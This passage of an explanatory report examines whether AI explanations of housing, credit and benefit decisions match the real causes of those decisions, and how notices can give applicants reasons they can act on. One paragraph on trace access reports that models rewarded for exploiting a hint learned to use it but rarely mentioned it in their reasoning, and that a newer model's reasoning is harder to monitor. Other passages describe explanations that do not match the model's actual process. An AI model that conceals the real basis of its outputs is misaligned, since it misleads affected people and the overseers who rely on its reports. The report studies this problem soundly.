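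However, in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. At GPT-5.2's overall rate of 7.7 percent, 77 of every 1,000 explanations an office sent out would mislead readers about a similar case. The average gain was also much lower on moral dilemmas (6 percent) than on predicting diabetes (43 percent), and allocating scarce housing has elements of both tasks.

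The study argues that hint tests will become uninformative as hints stop swaying better models. Hints still swayed the models Young tested, which switched to the hinted option in 20 to 45 percent of runs on average. But hint tests check whether an explanation omits a known cause, whereas the prediction test measures whether explanations are useful overall. A 30 percent gain can help an auditor who reads thousands of explanations, but Ms Varga receives only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

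### Reading the model's internal activations

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also examine the *activations*, the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the next token. Karvonen and Marks's remedy for the hiring gaps relied on activations. Its success is direct evidence that a pattern in them representing race influenced decisions whose written explanations never mentioned race.

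Anthropic researchers gave a simpler demonstration in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible and described a correct way to add, but it did not match the processes the researchers had traced.

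The same work indicates that this is far from anything an office could put in a letter. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours of expert work, and Ms Varga's file runs to many pages. Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender, so their method would not have found a penalty for blank questions. Even a successful search yields a numerical pattern and its average influence. Ms Varga could not learn from that which rule the office applied or how to answer it.

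Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate technical findings like these into plain words. They also warn that the translation may leave out or invent causes, in which case the explanation would again not match the real reasons.

### Closed models and retired versions

Most institutions can't carry out even the tests that exist, because they lack the necessary access.

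| Check | What the tester needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning trace | The full trace from the original run | The vendor supplies only a summary, or the office discards the trace |
| Changing a fact and rerunning the file | The same prompt, documents, settings and model version | The vendor has retired that version |
| Reading the activations | The model's weights and specialists to analyse them | The vendor keeps the weights secret |

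A vendor's summary of a trace may also misrepresent the trace. Model retirement is a particular problem for appeals. If the vendor withdraws the model before Ms Varga's hearing, nobody can rerun her file without the blank questions, and a newer version might treat those questions differently. An office can avoid both problems by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, though it may have to accept a weaker model and run it on its own machines.

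Full access to the trace may also become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor, so readers of its traces have more difficulty spotting errors or misconduct. Chen and co-authors had found earlier that models can learn behaviour in training that their stated reasoning leaves out. When they rewarded models for answers that exploited a hint, the models learned to use it, but their traces mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

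### People misreport their reasons too

An institution accused of sending out unfaithful reasons can reply that its staff do the same. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case that people do this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They had shoppers choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when asked. Roy and colleagues found that order also affects hiring models, with the order of two CVs influencing which one a model picked. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, mentions later experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly altered.

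Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of their own behaviour resembled outsiders' guesses, and concluded that both drew on common ideas about what usually causes what. The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did slightly better, because their explanations were more useful than an outsider's. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things, but it counts against treating human testimony as a reliable standard that models fail to meet.

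The reply supports Zerilli and his co-authors' objection to holding machines to a higher standard than people. It doesn't show that an office may accept a model's explanation without checking it, because the law has never treated employers' or officials' explanations that way. Since 1973, American discrimination law has let workers argue that an employer's stated reason is a pretext, and they can use comparisons with other employees to prove it. Questioning under oath also helps test stated reasons, as Justin Fox's testimony about the humanities grants showed. A lawyer can ask a model more questions, but each answer is another generated text with the same weakness as the first.

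Wang proposes a standard for models that explain human choices, and it applies here too. Evidence for an explanation should rule out the possibility that one process made the choice and another produced a story to fit it. An explanation from a caseworker or a model can be convincing whether or not it describes how the choice was made.

### When a sound argument is enough

A more ambitious reply is that the causes of a decision don't matter. A proof is just as valid if the mathematician first thought of the theorem in a dream. An appeal court likewise examines a judgment's facts and law without investigating what else may have influenced the judge. On this view, Ms Varga needs a good justification for the decision about her shelter place, and she can assess one without knowing anything about the model. If her notice states that her sister can house the family until March, cites a published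 rule that gives such households lower priority, and draws a conclusion from the two, she can dispute the fact, the rule or whether the conclusion follows.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using rationales in roughly this way, as arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh. A model might set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the official. If he weighs that evidence and decides by the published rule, the reasons for the decision are his own, and how the model produced its summary matters much less. He needs time and the full file to do that, and a review as short as those in Nevada's unemployment appeals may not be enough.

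The argument works best where the facts and the rule allow only one result. It is weaker where they leave room for judgement, as they usually do in the close cases that people appeal. In the experiment on split appeal rulings, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in the same model's answers, even though they reached opposite results. If a good argument exists for either outcome, the quality of the argument can't explain why the applicant got one outcome rather than the other.

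The unstated factor that decided the case may be one the institution is not allowed to use. American lenders, for example, are not allowed to consider an applicant's religion. If Claude Sonnet 4 turned down an applicant, citing her debts, she could check the debt ratio, find it correct and accept the decision without learning that she might have been approved if her application had mentioned a different religion. The reason given for each refusal would hold up to scrutiny, but the lender would still be treating religious groups differently.

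An unpublished criterion causes the same problem even if it is lawful. The detention in *Lumba* was unlawful even though the published policy would have justified it. The person affected also loses the chance to respond. If questions left blank decided Ms Varga's case but the notice cites her sister, she will collect proof that her sister is moving away and then lose again. Although Herrewijnen and colleagues are interested in rationales as arguments, they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

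An office can meet this objection without describing the model's computation. It has to show that the reasons in the notice are enough to justify the result under the published rules, and that no unlawful or unpublished criterion would have changed it. Ms Varga can check for herself whether the reasons are enough. She can't check for a hidden criterion from her notice alone, because that depends on how the system treats many files. Only matched-pair tests on the office's own set-up can support the claim that there is none, however well the model writes. The office has less to prove if a separate set of explicit rules makes the decision and the model only puts it into words.

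## Building a rationale a person can check and act on

Even if explicit rules decide Ms Varga's case, her housing office still has to choose what to put in the notice. The table compares four methods it could use.

| Method | What the institution needs | What the person receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reason codes | A numerical score with a fixed list of inputs | "Income too low, debts too high" | She corrects one item and gets another refusal |
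| Counterfactual explanation | A system it can rerun with altered details | "With $500 more income a month, we would have approved you" | The change is beyond her, or the cut-off has moved when she reapplies |
| Findings on each criterion | Published criteria and the full file | A finding on every criterion, with the passage behind it | The office misses or misreads a passage |
| Rules in code | The published rules as a program, and facts taken from the file | The rules that applied and the facts they used | A wrong fact or a badly translated rule produces a wrong result |

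### Ranked reason codes

Many lenders score each applicant and explain a refusal with *reason codes*. These are stock phrases such as "debts too high", each tied to one input of the score. Software calculates how many points the applicant lost on each input and prints the phrases for the few inputs with the largest losses. The format suits American credit law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons.

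The hard part is dividing the lost points among inputs that affect one another. Suppose Ms Varga applies for a loan to pay a rental deposit, and the lender scores her on income, debts and length of credit history. The table shows the score with her values for some inputs and a typical applicant's values for the rest.

| Inputs with Ms Varga's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Income | 62 |
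| Debts | 64 |
| History | 66 |
| Income and debts | 46 |
| Income and history | 58 |
| Debts and history | 60 |
| All three | 42 |

Her low income costs 8 points if her debts are typical (70 to 62) but 18 if they are as high as they really are (64 to 46), because this lender treats debts as more serious when income is low. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains of a coalition, averages the cost over every order in which one could add the inputs:

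φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in *S* have Ms Varga's values. For income, this gives

φ(income) = ⅓ (62 − 70) + ⅙ (46 − 64) + ⅙ (58 − 66) + ⅓ (42 − 60) = −13

The same calculation gives −11 for debts and −4 for credit history. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the 28-point gap between Ms Varga and the typical applicant. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so SHAP, the best-known software method built on this idea, often has to approximate.

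Ms Varga's notice would therefore list income, debts and credit history, in that order. If the lender approves scores of 50 and above, a typical income would take her to 60 and typical debts to 58, so either would be enough, but a longer credit history would take her only to 46. If the cut-off is 65, she would need both a typical income and typical debts. The notice would be the same in both cases, because the Shapley values divide up the score and don't depend on the cut-off. The ranking can also change if the lender compares her with a typical approved applicant instead of a typical applicant.

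Reason codes work poorly for free-text files. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, point out that methods such as SHAP assume a table of predefined inputs and produce numbers rather than an account that connects the facts to the decision. They trained a small language model on American mortgage data to write its reasoning, then an explanation, then a decision. A separate component adjusts the tone for consumers, so that changes in tone don't affect the decision.

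The trained model scored about 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.73 when writing for experts and 0.77 when writing for consumers, which suggests that changing the audience changed some of its decisions. Consumers preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained version's. But Cheng and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the recorded decisions and for its tone, neither of which requires the explanation to be faithful.

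### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a method that takes the cut-off into account in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would produce the desired result. In their formulation, it looks for

arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

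The applicant's real details are *x*, the altered details are *x′*, *f* is the scoring system and *y′* is the score she needs. The squared term penalises altered details that miss the target, and *d* penalises details far from her own. In practice the software raises the weight λ until the altered details score close enough to the target. One of the distances they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

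where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much detail *k* usually varies among applicants. Dividing by it makes dollars of income comparable with, say, years at an address.

Suppose another lender uses a simpler score that starts at 20, adds 2 points for every $100 of monthly income and subtracts 3 points for every $1,000 of debt. Ms Varga earns $1,600 a month and owes $4,000, so she scores 40. She needs 50, which she could reach by earning $500 more a month or owing about $3,330 less. If the MAD is $400 for income and $2,000 for debt, the distances are 1.25 and 1.67, and the software will display the income change because its distance is smaller.

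That may be bad advice for a mother of two who is sleeping in her car. The distance measures how large a change is compared with the usual variation among applicants, not how hard it would be for her. An advice charity might get part of the debt written off long before she finds better-paid work. The lender could show her both options, and it should exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, 2019) shows how to do this for simple weighted scores, with a method that can also certify that no feasible change would reverse the decision.

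An institution can use the method of Wachter and her co-authors without publishing or even understanding the model. It does have to run the search on the system itself, because a language model's own suggestions about what would change its answer are unreliable. If the system's answers vary between runs, the institution has to run each altered file several times.

A counterfactual explanation also goes out of date. If the housing office had told Ms Varga in March how to reach 75, its advice would have been useless by April, when the last place went to a household with 81. A lender with a fixed cut-off can avoid this by promising to honour its advice for, say, six months. An office that ranks applicants against one another can't make that promise, so it can only tell them how close they came.

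### Findings on each criterion

A housing office that publishes its criteria can report what it found on each one. Suppose Ms Varga's city requires applicants for supported housing to meet three criteria. An officer, or a language model whose work an officer checks, goes through the file once for each criterion, records a finding and copies the passage that supports it.

| Criterion | Finding | Basis in the file |
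|---|---|---|
| Cares for a child under 18 | Met | Application form, question 3: two children |
| Had no safe place to sleep on at least 14 of the past 30 nights | Not met | Interview notes, page 2: "staying at her sister's" |
| Has a medical need that makes a shelter unsuitable | Cannot tell | Doctor's note gives no diagnosis |

Ms Varga can see that the nights in the car are missing, and that a fuller note from her doctor might settle the third criterion. She also knows which rule to challenge if she thinks a sofa shouldn't count as a safe place to sleep. "Cannot tell" must be a possible answer, because otherwise every gap in a file becomes a "met" or a "not met", as happened when ChatGPT had to label the humanities grants.

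The office also has to state how it combines the findings. Otherwise, it could list every finding accurately and still decide by an unpublished weighting. The method works better for deciding eligibility than for choosing between two families who both qualify.

Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the file, but this doesn't show whether the passage supports the finding or whether the office overlooked another one. If a language model made the finding, the passage it quotes may not be what led it to answer "not met". That matters less here than in a general explanation, because a reader can compare the finding with the passage and the rest of the file. Ms Varga is the best person to check the line about where she slept.

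### Letting published rules decide

An office can go further and let a program apply the criteria. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes this design for small consumer claims, such as those under €10,000. A language model reads the letters and receipts and turns them into structured facts, including names, amounts, dates and descriptions of the defect. A separate program then applies the version of the law in force in that jurisdiction. It produces the decision and a trace that lists, in order, each rule it applied and the facts it used for that rule. If the institution wants a letter, a language model can write one from the trace.

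*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives a small example. A medical trial accepts people aged 18 or over, and a doctor's note gives the patient's age as 52. The model writes "age = 52" and "age ≥ 18" as formal statements. A *solver*, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, finds no contradiction, so the patient meets the criterion.

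The same facts always produce the same result, and the program's trace accurately records how it applied the rules. The office could also send Ms Varga the list of facts before the program runs, so she could correct it. The step that extracts the facts would still need matched-pair tests, because a model might read the same account of a night in a car differently depending on the applicant's name.

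A wrong fact leads to a wrong decision even when the rules are good. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) tested this design on ten Dutch disputes about whether a transaction made before a bankruptcy should stand. One question was whether the debtor had known the deal would harm creditors. In one case, all three language models wrongly found this unproven when they were given five earlier judgments to consult. The program then applied the law to that finding and returned the wrong verdict. A trace would at least have shown the losing side which finding to challenge.

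### Tests of translating benefit rules into code

Someone also has to write the rules as a program. Governments have mostly done this by hand and on a small scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists New Zealand's Better Rules programme, parts of French tax law written in a programming language called Catala, and an Australian state's regulation on community gaming, and concludes that most such work is still at the pilot stage.

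Writing out the rules this way can expose errors in existing software. *Closing the Loop* (2026) credits Catala with revealing a bug in the program that pays French family benefits. The program departed from the legislators' intent on fine distinctions that became visible only in the coded rules.

Language models might make it cheaper to translate rules into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports experiments by Georgetown University researchers, mainly with GPT-4o, on the rules for SNAP (the main American food assistance programme) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes).

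In one experiment, the researchers gave the model official policy manuals and asked it 228 questions about them. Two reviewers, who knew the documents but were not experts on the states' policies, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The SNAP answers averaged above 4 for accuracy in all six states, but their average for completeness was never above 3.2 and was 1.74 in Georgia. An incomplete summary is dangerous as a source for code, because if it leaves out an exception, the code will refuse everyone the exception should protect.

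The model did better when it only had to fill in a template the researchers had written by hand. It got none of the SNAP income and asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas without the manuals, but filled in nearly every value correctly when given passages from them. One of the mistakes, about how long approval lasts in Georgia, arose because the relevant passage was missing from the collection and the model supplied a value anyway.

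The researchers then asked for a working program for one narrow question, whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They compared three ways of asking:

- With a short instruction and the policy text, the model wrote a program that sometimes crashed and gave wrong answers. One rule depended on the applicant's school status, which the program never asked for.
- With detailed instructions, the program was partly correct, the best result of the three.
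- With separate steps for a summary, an outline and the final code, the program didn't run at all. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59, such as those who are medically unfit. The outline exempted every carer, although the policy covers only those who care for a young child or an incapacitated person.

These results come from 2024, and newer models are better at this work. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that o3, a later OpenAI model, solved tax cases most successfully when it translated the relevant provisions itself. Some reported success rates measure only whether a computer can process the model's code, not whether the code states the right rule. For example, *Closing the Loop* cites a test in which 88.8 percent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid.

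When a policy is mistranslated into code in a way that changes outcomes, the code applies a rule that nobody can find in the published policy. Human programmers create such rules too. *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), by Denis Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani, examines unnoticed programming choices in French housing benefits. Publishing the code would let outsiders look for these choices, but Digital Government Hub reported in 2025 that no American government agency made its eligibility code open source. Vendors may not publish theirs either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a commercial-style eligibility engine that traces every result to the source legislation, but its developers share details of the architecture only under a non-disclosure agreement.

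Coded rules can also check notices that people or models have already written. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) used a language model to encode the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A solver then tested whether a notice's stated reason could justify the outcome under those rules.

In their main example, a county stopped a single person's benefits because of excess income. The file recorded $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver rejected it and identified the income rule.

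They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, and the solver was right 90 percent of the time in cases about students and every time in the other four categories. It was less reliable at identifying which provision was at fault, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The test was easy, because an agency is unlikely to approve someone for earning too much. Notices more often give a reason that is correct but incomplete, which this check would not detect.

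### How a true reason can mislead

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from American public housing. A family applies with net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from admission under the federal housing department's rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, received the rules and the application and wrote an explanation of the refusal. The explanation gave the assets as the reason, cited the right regulation and didn't mention the home.

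Everything in that explanation is true, and a solver like the one in California would accept it. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse the application because of the home. The family may have spent savings and months of waiting on a change that could not have been enough by itself.

A complete reason for refusal is a set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would not do so if any fact were left out. The housing family has two such reasons, each a single fact. Other reasons combine several facts. Under the food assistance rules, for example, the agency refuses someone who studies at least half-time and meets none of the exemptions for students. Changing either fact removes that reason.

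If a notice is to offer a way out, the facts it cites must include at least one from every independent reason for refusal. In symbols, let R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ be the reasons and C the set of cited facts that the person could change while still asking for the same thing. Some change to the facts in C can reverse the decision if and only if

C ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅ for every j from 1 to k

If C contains nothing from one of the reasons, changing C leaves that reason intact, and it is still enough for a refusal. If C contains something from every reason, the facts outside C don't include a complete reason, so at least one combination of new values for C leads to approval. For the housing family, R₁ = {assets}, R₂ = {home} and C = {assets}. C contains nothing from R₂, so no change to the assets can lead to approval. The notice would meet the condition if it also cited the home.

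One fact can be enough when all the reasons share it, as in one of the study's seven rule systems, where the reasons had a user's role in common. In the other six, at least 95 percent of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. Benefit rules tend to work this way because each disqualifying condition applies on its own. The requirement that all the reasons share a fact restates a known result, which Arunkumar uses to predict when correct explanations will fail.

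### How often models leave out a reason

To test the prediction, Arunkumar wrote simplified versions of the seven systems as programs. Three cover American food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four decide requests in software, such as a request to edit a shared document. The test cases were 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons. Twenty language models, given various instructions, wrote 141,750 explanations of the refusals. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons.

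Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The author also listed the cited facts by hand for 200 explanations, and the check gave the same result with either list for 95 percent of them.

The standard instruction asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. When a refusal had several reasons, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, met the condition 92 to 99 percent of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion weights met it 44 to 97 percent of the time, and those with 8 to 21 billion met it 23 to 70 percent of the time. Models met it less often as the number of reasons grew.

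| Reasons for refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row is based on only 34 refusals, in which applicants would have had to change four or five facts on average. Official commentary on American credit rules advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants. A lender that follows this advice could leave out a fact the applicant would need to change.

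Checking whether an explanation's reasons are correct does not show whether it gives the applicant a way to succeed. In random pairs of one explanation that did and one that didn't, a check for whether the explanation gave a true reason scored the first higher 49 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Among the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the applicant without a way to succeed.

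Language models used as judges missed the same problem when asked whether the reasons were true. Three of them gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked whether changing the cited facts would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna ranked the better explanation higher 97 percent of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67 percent. An office that reviews its notices should therefore ask its reviewers what would happen if the applicant did everything the notice suggests.

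The simplest remedy was to add one sentence to the prompt asking the model to name every rule behind the refusal. This raised success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The explanations became longer, and most small models included more facts irrelevant to the refusal.

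Asking three small models what the applicant should change made almost no difference to their results. They did best when the prompt included a full list of reasons computed by the program, meeting the condition 95 percent of the time on average. An office whose rules are in code can produce such a list for every refusal.

The prompt also has to include the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97 to 58 percent overall and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing. An office that gives a model only the file and the outcome and has it write the letter risks a similar drop.

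Even these rates overstate how useful the advice was. An explanation meets the condition if some change to the cited facts would work, whether or not it specifies that change. Arunkumar therefore reran the program with the exact changes that three small models recommended. When prompted to say what would need to change, the models gave explanations that met the condition 25 to 34 percent of the time, but following their advice as written led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. When 13 models, including two commercial ones, wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases.

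The study is a preprint by a single author, and its rules are much simpler than the real ones. It reduces each system to at most ten facts, and its food assistance rules cover only people who live alone. It also gives every possible combination of facts equal weight, so its rates don't describe real applicants, many of whom probably have only one reason against them. But the condition holds for any fixed set of rules, not just these simplified ones, and the housing example needs only the two bars in the federal regulation.

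### When no change would help

Some applicants can't change the fact that bars them. Under American rules, people on a lifetime sex offender register are permanently barred from public housing, and someone who already has a bachelor's degree cannot get a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students. Among refusals with several reasons under the simplified rules, no change could help in 45 percent of food assistance cases, 70 percent of student aid cases and 86 percent of public housing cases once such facts were held fixed. These are also percentages of combinations of facts, not of people. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models would tell an applicant that nothing could be done.

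When an applicant is ineligible because of something she can't change, the notice should say so plainly. If it lists only the things she could change, it will encourage her to work on them for nothing. The notice might read: "You cannot qualify for this grant because you already have a bachelor's degree. No change to your application would alter this." It could then point to other aid with different rules, such as a loan, which may pay her fees.

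An office should also tell people whether a bar is permanent or temporary. Public housing rules exclude people for three years after an eviction for drug-related crime, with an exception for those who complete rehabilitation. Someone excluded under this rule needs to know when she can reapply and what the conditions for the exception are. If Ms Varga meets every criterion but misses out because the city has only ten places, she needs to know that nothing in her application was wrong, where she stood on the list and whether she has to apply again.

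An office's records may be wrong even about facts that nobody can change. The office might have recorded an applicant's immigration status incorrectly or confused her with someone who has the same name. The notice therefore has to identify the record behind the finding and explain how to dispute it, even when she has no other way to change the outcome. It should also list any other reasons for refusal. Otherwise she could spend months getting her immigration record corrected, apply again and only then learn that her assets are over the limit.

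## What affected people, officials and appeal bodies do with explanations

A list of every reason for refusal helps Ms Varga only if she can find the mistake in it and knows whom to tell. How her housing office writes the notice affects both.

### What to put in the notice

Suppose the office refuses her supported housing because of its findings on two of the three criteria. It could send this letter:

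> Dear Ms Varga,
>
> We have decided not to offer you supported housing. You can still have the emergency shelter place we offered you on 2 May.
>
> We keep supported housing for families who would not be safe or well in a shelter, and we have published three criteria for it. You meet the first, because you care for two children (your application form, question 3). We refused you because of the other two, and either would have been enough.
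>
> You must have had no safe place to sleep on at least 14 of the past 30 nights. We counted none, because you told us you were staying at your sister's (our interview notes, page 2).
>
> You must have a medical need that makes a shelter unsuitable. We could not tell whether you have one, because your doctor's note gives no diagnosis (note of 10 April).
>
> An AI system summarised your interview and drafted a finding on each criterion. Our officer, Daniel Horvat, read your full file and made the decision. We enclose the AI summary.
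>
> If we have a fact wrong, or have missed something important about your family, you can call Ana Reyes on the number above. She can correct your file and change the decision. Please tell her the dates of any nights you slept somewhere unsafe, and ask your doctor to explain why a shelter would not suit you. If you then meet all three criteria, you will join the waiting list. It has 31 families on it, and we have about ten places a month.
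>
> You can also ask a different officer to review the decision. We must receive your request by 1 June.

Ms Varga can see from the words "either would have been enough" that correcting the record of where she slept won't get her a place unless she also gets a better note from her doctor. The paragraph on AI is specific about who did what. If the office had written only that it "uses AI to improve its services", she would not know that there was a summary or that she could compare it with what she said.

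The letter separates corrections from reviews because a wrong fact may take one phone call to fix, while a dispute about what counts as a safe place needs a second officer. The law often sets how long the recipient has to respond, but she may not know when that period began, so the letter gives the deadline as a date.

The sentence about families who would not be safe or well in a shelter explains what the criteria are for. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need this information as much as they need an account of how the system works, and that research on explainable AI has mostly neglected it. If Ms Varga knows the purpose of the criteria, she can argue that applying a rule in her case defeats that purpose.

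The office could instead send a letter like this:

> Dear Ms Varga,
>
> Thank you for your application. We considered it carefully, using all the information available to us. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you supported housing because your circumstances do not meet our criteria. We use advanced technology and human judgement to consider every applicant fairly and individually.

This letter is polite and uses the word "because", but the office could send it to every applicant it refuses. The humanities grantees received letters like this, identical except for the grant number. An office can check a notice by asking whether its reasons would still make sense if it were sent to the next applicant.

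### Which mistakes readers catch

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people notice bad decisions. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, and the University of Warwick asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions about invented applicants. Participants imagined being the applicant, read a profile, the decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They knew that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right, and three were wrongful refusals, each with a different kind of mistake.

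The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm used and how important each was. The third combined elements of those two, and the fourth added the exact rule. The table gives the approximate percentage of each group that challenged each wrongful refusal.

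| Mistake behind the refusal | Data list | Factors used | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender had a wrong fact | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| The algorithm relied on a single fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| The algorithm ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Almost all participants noticed when the lender recorded a debt collection that was not in the applicant's profile. Far fewer objected when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000, and those who saw the exact rule objected least. Yet participants who saw more than the data list were 4 to 6 percentage points more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. The extra text may also have made the mistakes harder to spot.

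The result for wrong facts is good evidence for listing each fact and its source, although the participants had the correct facts in front of them and a real applicant has to remember hers. The results for bad rules are less certain because the researchers used a simplified model of who misses payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and a participant who accepted a wrong refusal could lose only a small bonus.

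The experiment's results also don't justify hiding the rule from Ms Varga. Participants only had to click "challenge", but she has to persuade a reviewing officer, which is hard if she doesn't know what rule he will apply. Her notice still needs to prompt her to question the rule as well as the facts, so the sample letter invites her to call if the office has "missed something important about your family". The experiment did not include such an invitation, so an office should test whether it works.

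### Explanations that calm people

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a bad result. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

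With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it reached the recommendation. Both averages were still above the middle of the scale. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust to participants' feeling that the court respected them.

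The press release presents these results as encouraging for courts. They are encouraging if the rulings were right, but the release mentions no comparison between sound and faulty rulings. The small difference between the two explanations is also a reason for caution. A general account of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation, even though a court can give the same general account to every litigant and nobody can use it to find a mistake in their own case.

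Imagining that you have lost a case is also very different from actually losing one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the British evidence, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose legal matters went through them. Evaluators had mostly questioned the staff who operate the tools.

A 1978 experiment suggests that a reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if given a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93 percent if given an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

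Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They had 30 people use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and the third saw *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. For example, this group read that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

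Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones. Both groups given explanations also tended to rate the app as more trustworthy than the group without them did, and they found the explanations similarly adequate. With ten people in each group, all with a background in IT, this is only a hint, but it is worrying because the empty explanation led some people to override a preference they knew about.

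Other results suggest that the effect has limits. When Langer's researchers had 20 pages to copy, 24 percent of people agreed to the request whether they heard an empty reason or none, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real reason. Losing a home matters more than waiting for a photocopier, so Ms Varga may well read her letter more critically than the people in the library listened. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that weak explanations made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people trusted accurate models more, and human-like explanations did not generally raise their trust.

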